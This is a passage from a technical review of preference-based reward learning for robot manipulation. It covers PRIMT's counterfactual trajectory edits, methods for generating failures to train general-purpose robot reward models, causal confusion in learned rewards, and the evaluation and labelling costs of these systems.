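This matters less than it seems to for the ordinary preference loss. The open door appears in both trajectories, so its reward cancels, and the reward model learns only that gripping the handle is better than missing it, which is correct.

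A simulator could work out the real consequences by running the edited actions from that point on. The copy would then be physically possible, but it would also differ from the original at every later step. The preference loss would spread the credit over all those steps, mostly teaching the model that an open door is better than a closed one, which is correct but teaches it less about the grip. If only the grip counted as edited, the consistency term would make this worse by training the model to give open and closed doors the same reward. PRIMT's auxiliary loss therefore works best when the copy leaves out the consequences of the edit.

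The missing consequences are a bigger problem for the check. To judge the copy correctly, the language model has to detect that the gripper missed the handle and infer that the door could not have opened. If it uses only the end of the trajectory, both attempts will look successful. The label also doesn't show how serious the mistake was. Missing the handle ruins the attempt, but it gets the same label as a brief hesitation that barely matters.

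Edits can also leave traces unrelated to the task, and research on reward models for text has found a similar problem. In *RATE*, Reber et al. (2025) measure how a reward model responds to one attribute, such as length, by using language models to rewrite answers. They warn that the rewriting can also change other things and substantially bias the result. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, so that both versions in the comparison carry the side effects.

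PRIMT always labels the edited copy as the worse of the pair. If the language model's edits tend to be slightly jerky or use rounded numbers, the reward model can fit these pairs by learning to penalize jerky motion or rounded numbers. It would then seem to have learned from the edits while learning little about the task. Reber and colleagues' remedy could also work for robots. The language model would edit a step and then edit it back, and the program would compare the two edited versions.

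### Results with and without the edits

The final success rate on the door-opening and object-picking tasks fell significantly when Wang and colleagues removed the edited trajectories, and also when they kept the trajectories but removed the auxiliary loss. They report both results only as learning curves, without exact numbers.

They also measured how closely the learned reward matched the true reward at individual steps. The measure is

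$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward, $\hat r_t$ is the learned reward and $\bar r$ is the average true reward, all after scaling the rewards to a common range. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

| Task | Full PRIMT | Without the auxiliary loss | Without edited trajectories |
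|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The full method scores best on every task, often by a wide margin. This result is the strongest evidence that the edits and the auxiliary loss work together.

Without the auxiliary loss, the edits improved the match on three tasks but made it worse than using no edits on opening a door and picking up an object. That would be surprising if each edit changed only one step, because removing the auxiliary loss would then only give the edited pairs less weight, and the score should usually fall between those of the other two versions. It seems more likely that many edits changed several steps, as a pause does, and that the auxiliary loss limited the harm from these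 edits or made them more useful. The results could also vary a lot between runs. Wang and colleagues give no spread for these scores and don't report how many trajectories they used.

A low $R^2$ also doesn't always mean a bad reward. Suppose the true reward over five steps is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the learned reward is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The learned reward gives credit for progress and would probably be easier to train on, but its $R^2$ is −0.09. A constant reward of 0.2, from which the robot would learn nothing, has a higher $R^2$ of 0. The success rates are therefore important supporting evidence, but they cover only two of the five tasks.

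### Did the edit find the cause?

These results show that PRIMT's edited trajectories are useful, but they don't show that the language model found the steps that mattered. The version without edits also had fewer pairs to learn from, so some of the benefit could come from having more data. Some could also come from learning that disturbances to a good trajectory are usually bad.

A good control would be to edit randomly chosen steps, keeping the size of the changes, the check and the number of stored copies the same. If the robot learned just as well, the language model's causal reasoning would be adding little, and random edits would need much less computation. If it learned more slowly, the choice of steps would matter.

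Another control would remove the auxiliary loss but multiply the preference loss on edited pairs by $1+\lambda$. This should make no difference for single-step edits, so any gap between the two versions would have to come from edits that changed several steps. Researchers could then check whether delays or smoothing were responsible.

People could also help test the edits. Asking them when the preferred trajectory in the original pair became better than the other, then comparing their answers with the language model's choices, would work better than showing them two nearly identical videos. This would take longer than a normal comparison, but a small sample would be enough to show whether the model usually picks the right moments.

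## Generating failures to train general-purpose robot reward models

The methods so far train a separate reward model for each task, but other methods train one model for many tasks. Such a model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and scores how well the robot did. Robometer, the model trained to compare robot videos, can also be used this way.

General-purpose reward models need examples of failure, which are scarce. Most robot datasets are made to teach robots by imitation, so their creators keep the successes and usually discard the failures. The training data contains thousands of examples of cups set down safely and hardly any of cups that tip over at the last moment.

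Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent reward models against human judgement on real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score the results. The models ranked pairs of attempts the same way as the evaluators 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, and 52 to 62% of the time for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a nearby bowl. All three models gave the attempt high rewards even though the lid hit the bowl.

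Several research groups responded in 2026 by deliberately generating failures. They label each failure based on how they made it or on a check of what happened, so no rater has to compare two trajectories.

### Four ways to make a failure

The easiest way to generate a failure is to keep a successful video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. Cutting the video off before the pepper reaches the pot is just as easy. Neither method creates new motion, so these failures show a competent robot doing the wrong task or stopping early, but never a gripper losing its hold.

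A program can create new motion by disturbing a successful trajectory and running the result in a simulator or on a real robot. PRIMT's counterfactual edits also change the motion, but PRIMT doesn't run the edited trajectories afterwards. The last option is a video world model, which predicts future frames from a starting image and a sequence of robot actions.

| Method | New motion? | What determines the outcome | Main risk |
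|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | No | The original recording | The video may partly satisfy the new instruction |
| Shortened video | No | The original recording | The task may already be finished at the cut |
| Disturbed motion, then run | Yes | A simulator or a real robot | The robot may succeed anyway |
| Video world model | Yes, or old motion in a new scene | The model's prediction | The video may show a success or something impossible |

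### Relabelling successes in RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) generates failures from successful demonstrations by using wrong instructions and shortened videos. The demonstrations come from Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million of them from 22 kinds of robot.

For each video, GPT-5 mini describes the scene and plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A smaller language model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 (no progress) to 4 (one minor requirement missed). The original instruction scores 5. GPT-5 mini checks the finished set and rejects it if the scores are inconsistent. The labels therefore depend partly on a language model's judgement, even though nobody compares trajectories.

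The dataset has 54,135 examples, with 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. Of these, 9,337 are RoboArena attempts with human scores, although Lee and colleagues describe all the examples as automatically generated. People checked every test example and removed those with unjustified labels.

The researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on this data and tested them alongside 20 others. The table gives the average error on the five-point scale for some of the 22 models. The overall figure weights 23 groups of videos equally, one of which is RoboArena.

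| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward 8B before fine-tuning) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall figure probably overstates GPT-5 mini's performance. The model planned and checked many of the test labels, so examples it handled poorly were less likely to reach the test set. On RoboArena, where people set the scores, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B.

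Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without the generated failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.806 with the failures and 0.797 without). The other 22 groups contain successful demonstrations and failures made from them by the same process as the training data. A model trained only on scores of 5 for a particular robot will tend to predict 5, so it is bound to do badly on those groups.

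This is good evidence that generated failures teach a model to recognise other generated failures, but much weaker evidence that they help it recognise natural ones. The RoboArena result doesn't settle that question either, because both versions had trained on thousands of natural failures from the same type of robot, which left less for the generated ones to add. A better test would use natural failures on robots that RoboArena doesn't cover.

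Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model to train a real robot arm on two tasks. They used DSRL, a reinforcement learning method that leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
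| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

These are large improvements on tasks the reward model had not seen in training. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a reward model trained without generated failures, so it is unclear how much those failures contributed.

### Failures with a known moment

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) generates new motion in a simulator. A program plans a pick-and-place task in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and disturbs the motion to cause a particular kind of failure. It switches off collision avoidance to make the arm hit something, or shifts the grasp so that the gripper misses the object and closes on air. It can also twist the arm on the way to the target so that the object falls.

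The simulator records when the failure happens, so the program can score every frame. If the robot drops the object, the score rises until the drop and then declines. If the robot hits something and recovers, the score dips and then rises again. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem, because the labels already mark when the failure happened. But the researchers chose the shapes of these curves, and other people might give a late drop more or less credit.

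A disturbed trajectory doesn't always fail. A gripper that closes in slightly the wrong place may still catch the object, so the program discards any supposed miss in which the object moved more than slightly.

Such checks matter a great deal, according to Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran every altered version in a simulator. In the training set, 580 of the 822 altered versions still succeeded. They then trained a world model that also predicts how well a sequence of actions will turn out. Trained on the correct labels, it rated successful actions 0.282 higher than failing ones on average. When they labelled all 822 as failures, the gap shrank to 0.103.

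The DenseReward dataset has 26,579 trajectories, of which 12,481 come from this simulator and the rest from existing collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.230 on the same test, but the comparison is unfair because the test labels follow Fang and colleagues' own curves and RoboReward learned to score whole attempts, not individual frames.

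Fang and colleagues also used DSRL on a real robot. When they added their reward, the success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, so the gains are two and three extra successes, which could easily be luck.

### Rendering failures with a world model

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) reuses recorded failures. In the main experiment, a two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. A program inserts the motion from a recorded failure, such as a dropped reel, into the motion from a successful recording. A world model then generates a video of what would happen, starting from the first image of the successful recording.

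The researchers combined each of 27 failures with two successful recordings and generated two videos of each combination, for a total of 108. They kept 75 as examples of failure, and 69 of those showed the intended kind of failure. Vision-language models labelled what each video showed, and people reviewed the results. If the researchers had instead labelled every video with the intended failure, the videos would not have supported more than a third of the labels.

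World models also tend to predict success. When Xu and colleagues gave one action sequences that had failed in a simulator, it predicted that about 80% would succeed. Another, adapted to its scene using only successful demonstrations, predicted video of a real arm moving a cup. For 65 of 71 failed attempts, its prediction looked more like the successful outcome than what actually happened.

Santhosh and colleagues trained their world model on failures as well as successes, which should reduce this bias. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) takes a similar approach and includes near misses because they are hard to tell from successes. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the videos afterwards. One of its four checks estimates the arm's movement from the video and compares it with the movement the world model was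 supposed to render.

A wrong prediction can be harmless if the reward model takes only video as input. A video of a reel falling on the table is a valid example of failure even if the real reel would not have fallen, as long as the label matches the video. A wrong prediction is more harmful if the reward model also scores actions, as PRIMT's does, because the example would pair actions with a result they don't produce.

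Santhosh and colleagues used their videos to train a failure detector, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Trained on 66 real recordings, the detector found 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 successful attempts. When the 75 generated failures were added to its training data, it found 33 of the failures and raised no false alarms. The improvement is clear, but the two versions were also trained for different numbers of updates, and the researchers corrected some of the test labels after looking at false alarms.

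### Comparing four sources of failure

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, asked which failures are worth collecting. They kept the tasks and the successful robot demonstrations the same and changed only the source of the failures.

| Source | How the failure happens | Who scores it | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | A person moves the arm through a failure, and the arm replays it | A person | 5 |
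| Policy rollouts | A general-purpose robot policy, π0, tries the task | A person | 20 |
| Human video | A person does the task by hand and fails on purpose | A person | 20 |
| Simulation | A program disturbs a successful demonstration in a copy of the real scene | The simulator | 30 |

The hand-guided failures take the most work, because someone has to guide the arm, put the objects back and film the replay. Policy rollouts take about half as long to collect, but nobody controls what goes wrong. Human videos need no robot. Simulation needs one real demonstration and some work to build the scene, after which generating more failures takes almost no work.

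The five tasks were putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups. Every attempt received a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In the simulation, each task had about five milestones, such as touching the object and gripping it securely, and the score rose by 0.2 each time the robot reached the next one. The program ran each disturbed trajectory in two simulators and kept it only if it failed in both with the same score. The simulation is the only one of the four sources whose labels come entirely from the construction process.

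Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on each source. Robometer learns partly from comparisons, so the training program used the scores to form pairs of attempts. It paired two imperfect attempts only if their scores differed by at least 0.2, which excluded pairs in which neither attempt was clearly better.

The evaluation used 250 human-scored real attempts by two other robot policies. With five attempts per task, each of the four sources improved Robometer, and the hand-guided failures helped most. Human videos improved the ranking of attempts more than policy rollouts did, even though the videos show a hand instead of a gripper.

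Tian and colleagues argue that disturbed successes can't reproduce the failures of a robot reacting to its own mistakes, such as knocking a cup over and then chasing it across the table. Only the policy rollouts contain this kind of failure, yet they were no better than deliberate failures at this scale. The objection may still be right for larger datasets, since five uncontrolled attempts may include few useful mistakes.

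Fine-tuning also mattered. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues put the same kinds of examples in a prompt for GPT-4o, its scores barely changed. Tian and colleagues had more success with GPT-5. Written descriptions of failures did little, but adding videos raised its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. GPT-5 may learn better from examples in its prompt than GPT-4o does.

### Why more failures can make the reward worse

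Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also tried larger amounts of data from the three cheaper sources. Ten policy rollouts per task worked as well as five hand-guided attempts, but 20 left Robometer worse than before fine-tuning. Simulated failures helped up to about ten per task, but 25 to 30 also left the model worse than before fine-tuning. The amount of human video made little difference.

The cause may be the extra training steps rather than the extra data. The number of steps was three times the number of trajectories, so more data also meant more updates to a model that was already good. Too many updates on a narrow set of tasks can damage what a model learned earlier. Training for the same number of steps on each amount of data would separate the two explanations.

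Realistic images mattered only with more data. With five simulated attempts per task, plain objects without textures worked as well as detailed copies of the real scene. With ten, the detailed version improved Robometer, while the plain version made it worse than before fine-tuning. The two versions used different simulators, so differences in physics could partly explain this.

### From better scores to better robots

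Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then trained π0 with DSRL on three of the tasks: removing the lid, pouring and stacking cups. They tested each policy 20 times per task, in random order and without the evaluator knowing which policy was running. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer as the reward and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. The version fine-tuned with hand-guided failures gave the highest average.

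Some of this gain came from fixing one bad reward. π0 could already stack cups 45% of the time, but training it with the original Robometer reduced its success rate to 5%. Some cups were stacked from the start, so Robometer gave a score of around 0.5 before the robot had moved any. Getting back to 45% on this task alone would have raised the three-task average from 40% to 53%.

The ranking of the four sources is less certain. Averages of 73.3% and 60% correspond to 44 and 36 successes in 60 attempts, and chance could produce that gap even before counting the variation between training runs. The results support using any of these sources over none, but they give little reason to collect hand-guided failures if other failures take less work to produce.

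Reward models that scored better on the 250 test attempts did not reliably produce better policies. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the correlation between ranking quality and the robot's success was 0.40, but with so few points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The correlation between how well a model told successes from failures and the robot's success was 0.24. The test scores were enough to identify the bad cup-stacking reward but not to rank the good ones.

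Lee and colleagues had found a much stronger correlation, 0.83, between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success in simulation. The two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues' reward models ranged from poor to good because they included an untrained model and checkpoints from different stages of training. Most of the models in the later study were decent, and small differences between them are harder to detect. The robot's reward in the later study also included a person's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded, so the reward model had less influence on the policy.

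### What this means for generated comparisons

A system like PRIMT could build comparisons from generated failures, for example by pairing a successful trajectory with a near miss. Relabelled videos are enough to teach a reward model to follow the instruction, but if the robot's usual mistakes are slips and drops, the failures need newly generated motion. A program should then run each failure and label the actual outcome. Five to ten failures per task seems a sensible start, with a set of real, human-scored attempts to detect when more data starts to make the reward model worse.

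The evidence for this advice comes mostly from large models already trained on data from many robots. RL-SaLLM-F and PRIMT train a reward model from scratch for each task, so they may need more failures or different ones.

It is also unclear how well these findings apply when a rater judges the pairs. People scored individual attempts in some of the studies, but nobody measured whether generated failures made comparisons easier. Near misses are useful for training but, like other similar pairs, can be hard for a person to judge. A video paired with the wrong instruction is easy to judge, but the judgment doesn't show how the robot should move.

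A blind test with human raters could show which of the four sources produces failures that are clear enough to compare.

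## Checking the learned reward and counting the cost

A designer who adds generated trajectories needs to know whether they improved the learned reward. The usual check is to set aside some of the rater's answers and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. This is a sensible first check, but a reward model can score very well on it and still train the robot to do something useless.

### High accuracy, failed policies

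*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) demonstrated the problem on three simulated tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. In the others, an assistive robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on their arm. For each task, the researchers made 324 trajectories by adding random actions to an expert policy, and a scripted teacher compared all 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

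| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward (277 compared with 124 for feeding), so the policy training had worked and the fault was in the reward.

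In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that a smaller distance in front of the mouth is better, which is correct until the spoon reaches the mouth. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth has a distance of −10 cm, which the model scored as better still, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching data, states with a high true reward happened to have slightly faster joints, so the reward model gave some reward for speed, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

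These are cases of causal confusion, because neither pattern made the behaviour good. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so they contained the same patterns and could not reveal the mistake. It became visible when the robot looked for high rewards in places the data didn't cover.

More comparisons helped substantially on only one task. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success rates on the other two tasks never exceeded 10%. Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. In tests with imperfect raters, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

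These reward models learned from a fixed set of trajectories, whereas RL-SaLLM-F and PRIMT keep collecting preferences on the robot's newer behaviour, so a rater can object if the robot starts moving the spoon behind someone's head. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this, adding ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, and the policies remained poor. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and each round included only brief training, so it doesn't show that PEBBLE's loop would fail too.

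### How a generator can mislead the reward model

Generated trajectories can introduce new coincidental correlations between people's preferences and features unrelated to the task. Suppose a language model's program always lifts the gripper before moving it to the button, while the untrained robot stays near the table. The generated trajectories win most of the early comparisons because they approach the button, but they are also higher and smoother than the robot's own. A reward model could learn to reward height, and the robot might then raise its gripper as far as it will go.

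The risk is greatest in RL-SaLLM-F, where the generated trajectory is always preferred. In PRIMT, a rater can prefer the robot's trajectory, and later comparisons between two of the robot's own attempts should weaken the link between being generated and being preferred. Neither team tested for this.

One precaution is to remove inputs that are irrelevant to the task. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reaching task, the policy improved greatly. In RL-SaLLM-F, Tu and colleagues also cut the state from 39 numbers to 17, mainly by leaving out object rotations.

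But removing an input the reward model needs can be just as harmful. In another feeding test, the success rate fell from 97% to 4% when the model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth and spilled what was on it.

### Adding a reason to each preference

A rater who explains a choice can rule out many coincidences at once. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot that must pick up a box large enough to hold toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, the comparisons alone can't show whether size or colour matters. The rater can make clear that it is size by adding "because it picks up the large box".

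The method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and uses a language model to turn the reason into another list, $\psi$. It then splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part that is unrelated to it:

$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\text{other}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

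Each part contributes to the trajectory's reward. Training requires the part that corresponds to the reason to explain the preference by itself. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories in the other part.

Suppose the preferred trajectory scores 5 points higher, with 1 point from size and 4 from colour. The ordinary preference loss is only 0.007, so training on it would barely change the reward. Under ReCouPLe, the loss from size alone is 0.31, and the penalty for colour is 16 before weighting. Training with ReCouPLe therefore increases the difference due to size and removes the difference due to colour.

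The researchers tested this by making a colour match the correct answer during training and then swapping the colours. The table compares the stricter version with a reward model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

| Test after the colours were swapped | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube, from coordinates | 60% | 82% |
| Picking up the larger cube, from images | 17% | 71% |
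| Pushing a puck, with a coloured background | 37% | 71% |
| Pushing a puck past a wall, with a coloured background | 23% | 76% |

An accuracy of 17% is far worse than guessing, which shows that the reward model was mostly relying on colour. The gains are large but not universal, since accuracy on the cube-pulling task fell from 91% to 86% when the researchers trained on four cube tasks using coordinates.

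Not every comparison needs a reason, since accuracy on the first test in the table was still 78% when only a quarter of them had one. Doubling the number of comparisons without adding reasons raised accuracy from 60% to only 69%.

The main weakness is that no person gave any of these reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In the main MetaWorld tests, a program picked the reason from the parts of the true reward, usually choosing one that strongly favoured the winner. People may give vague reasons, or mention something easy to notice instead of what decided their choice. A language model that misinterprets the task would produce a wrong reason along with a wrong label.

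### Plotting the reward over time

A quick way to find mistakes in a learned reward is to plot it along one good trajectory and one flawed one, as Tu and colleagues did for the button-pressing task. In the good trajectory, the arm moves straight to the button, presses it and stays there. In the flawed one, the arm wanders before pressing the button, then moves off it, so the button springs back. A useful reward should rise as the button goes down and fall when it comes back up.

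The reward learned by the full version of RL-SaLLM-F followed the true reward more closely than those learned by two reduced versions, especially on the flawed trajectory. In the version trained only on generated pairs, the reward peaked unexpectedly at step 146. In the version without generated pairs, the reward stayed high from step 130 to step 145, when it should have been lower. Tu and colleagues suggest that the language model's poor grasp of fine detail led to distorted trajectories and wrong labels.

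The flawed trajectory is more informative because the robot finishes the task but the task doesn't stay finished. If designers plot only successful attempts, a reward that rises only with time can look perfect. They should also plot both trajectories on the same scale, since scaling each curve separately can make a nearly flat reward look as if it responds strongly.

PEBBLE's reward followed the true reward even more closely, as expected, because it was trained on the scripted teacher's labels. Yet RL-SaLLM-F had the higher success rate on this task. A close match to the benchmark's reward is therefore useful evidence but not the goal. Also, two trajectories from one task are only enough to find obvious mistakes.

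### Comparing the reward with a reference

On a benchmark, researchers can compare the learned reward with the hidden true reward. The $R^2$ scores that favoured PRIMT compare the two at each step, but a harmless difference, such as extra reward for progress, can lower the scores. The scores also depend on which reward is treated as the true one. MetaWorld has had two sets of reward functions with different designs and scales, and *Meta-World+* warns that results based on one are not comparable with results based on the other.

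Outside a benchmark, the reference has to come from people. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that the reward produces:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1.

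In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to this score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked a reward function that trained a good policy. It also reduced the mental effort they reported.

When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 8 correct pairs out of 10 give 0.6. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), PEBBLE's learned rewards scored 0.47 for a walking robot and 0.88 for a running one, which correspond to about 73% and 94% of pairs ordered correctly. Like held-out accuracy, the coefficient can therefore miss mistakes that the chosen trajectories don't expose.

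*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) reports that a closer match to the true ranking did not necessarily produce a better policy. One explanation it offers is that a reward can be right almost everywhere but wrong in a small, very important region.

The remedy is to also check the learned reward on trajectories from the policy trained on it. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance that ignores reward changes that can't affect which policy is best. On the training data, a reward learned from a rater who sometimes erred was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers (0.136 compared with 0.165), but on the states the policies visited, it was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130).

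### Training a policy and watching it

The learned reward is meant to train a policy, so the designer has to train one and watch what it does as well as measure its return. When Tu and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F on the drawer-opening task, its policy earned a fairly good return because the true reward also gives credit for getting close to the drawer. The video showed that the arm reached the handle but didn't pull it.

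If the policy fails, the designer can use the learned reward to score both the failed attempt and a known good one. The reward is wrong if the failed attempt scores higher. If the good attempt scores higher, policy training has probably not found the behaviour that scores well. Tien and colleagues saw this second pattern with a simulated running robot, where the good policy scored 816 and the failed one 191 under the learned reward. More training or better settings might therefore have solved the problem.

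This check takes a lot of computation because each new reward needs a new training run. Muslimani and colleagues warn that designers who repeat the check many times can end up tuning the reward to one training algorithm or one version of the environment.

### Changing what should not matter

The colour-swap tests are a good template for checking any learned reward. The designer changes an irrelevant feature, such as the background or the colour of the object, and measures how much the reward changes. If the reward changes a lot, the reward model is wrongly relying on that feature.

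For rewards based on coordinates, Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each input at each time step changes the reward. In the feeding task, the reward responded to the spoon's position in the same way throughout. A correct reward's response would have reversed once the spoon passed the mouth.

Generated trajectories need their own version of this test. The designer could compare the rewards for a smooth generated trajectory that just misses the button and one of the robot's own that presses it clumsily. If the generated failure gets the higher reward, the reward model has probably learned to reward the generator's style. Adding generated failures to the training data should help, because the same style then also appears in trajectories that lose comparisons.

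### Ten attempts on a real arm

A test on real hardware can expose problems the simulator leaves out, such as delays and inaccurate sensors. Wang and colleagues trained PRIMT policies in simulation, then ran them on a Kinova Jaco arm. They compared PRIMT with an earlier system, *PrefCLM* (2024), in which several language models write functions to evaluate trajectories.

| Task | PRIMT | PrefCLM |
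|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Stacking one block on another | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

These results are encouraging, but ten attempts are very few. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% measured over ten trials has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one for lifting about 37% of the time, and the one for stacking about 17% of the time. For both tasks together, with 13 successes in 20 against 6 in 20, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

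A convincing comparison needs many more attempts. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that it takes about 356 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, and about 42 to tell 40% from 70%. Small tests are common because real trials are slow, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how one team took more care, running 50 attempts per task for each policy in random order, without the evaluators knowing which policy was running.

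The test also provides little evidence about how well the learned reward works on real data. PRIMT learned its reward in simulation, and only the finished policy ran on the arm. A stronger test would compare the reward model's scores for recordings of real successes and failures with people's rankings of the same recordings.

### PRIMT's results in simulation

The evidence from simulation is broader. Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight tasks, with five random seeds each. Three tasks came from MetaWorld (pressing a button, opening a door and sweeping an object into a target area) and three from ManiSkill (picking up an object, stacking cubes and inserting a peg). The other two were balancing and walking tasks from the DeepMind Control suite.

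PRIMT outperformed all four systems that learned from model-generated labels. Its final performance was 95% higher than RL-VLM-F's on MetaWorld, 117% higher on ManiSkill and 68% higher on the DeepMind Control tasks. It also came close to PEBBLE with an error-free scripted teacher, and outperformed it at sweeping and inserting the peg. A policy trained directly on the true dense reward beat PRIMT on every task, by 1.9% to 17.3%.

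The scripted teacher is not an upper limit on performance, because PRIMT also used generated and edited trajectories, which the scripted version apparently lacked. Wrong labels could therefore be reducing PRIMT's performance substantially despite its good results. Giving the scripted teacher the same trajectories would show how large that loss is.

The gap was wider on a harder task where two arms must fit a peg into a hole. PRIMT's final success rate was 64%, compared with 78% for the scripted teacher and 33% for RL-VLM-F. Wang and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and don't report how many runs it included.

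All these results come from the group that built PRIMT, and several of its members also built PrefCLM. They ran PrefCLM without its optional expert selection and human corrections, which is fair for comparing fully automatic systems but may not show PrefCLM at its best. An independent test would be especially useful because PRIMT has many parts and settings.

The benchmarks are also well known. MetaWorld's code had been public for years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have learned about its tasks, and even their reward functions, during training. A new mechanism with no published code would better test whether GPT-4o can write useful trajectories for an unfamiliar robot.

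PRIMT's training had no human raters, so these results don't show whether people would prefer the behaviour it learned.

### What the labels cost

Wang and colleagues report the average cost of using GPT-4o on each benchmark, at the prices they paid:

| Source of labels | MetaWorld | ManiSkill | DeepMind Control | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | $84 | $57 | $84 | 4.3–5.1 hours |
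| RL-SaLLM-F | $83 | $55 | $90 | 5.2–5.6 hours |
| PRIMT | $120 | $80 | $124 | 6.8–7.6 hours |
| People (estimate) | $1,000–2,000 | $1,000–2,000 | $1,000–2,000 | Not given |

PRIMT costs about 40% more than the other two systems, which seems reasonable if the performance gains hold up. On two tasks, using a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, cut the cost by 94% but also lowered performance by 16 to 26%. These figures exclude the time an engineer spends describing a new robot and task in the prompts.

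The human estimate assumes 20,000 labels at 5 to 10 cents each, and it is sensitive to how long an answer takes. If a comparison takes 30 seconds, that rate equals $6 to $12 an hour, and paying $15 an hour would raise the total to $2,500. People would need to answer fewer than 20,000 queries if models handled the easy ones.

A more basic problem is that the estimate assumes human labels would match the scripted ones and only cost more. The accompanying performance figure was obtained with the scripted teacher. If the benchmark's reward omits something, the scripted labels omit it too, and the final score can't reveal the omission.

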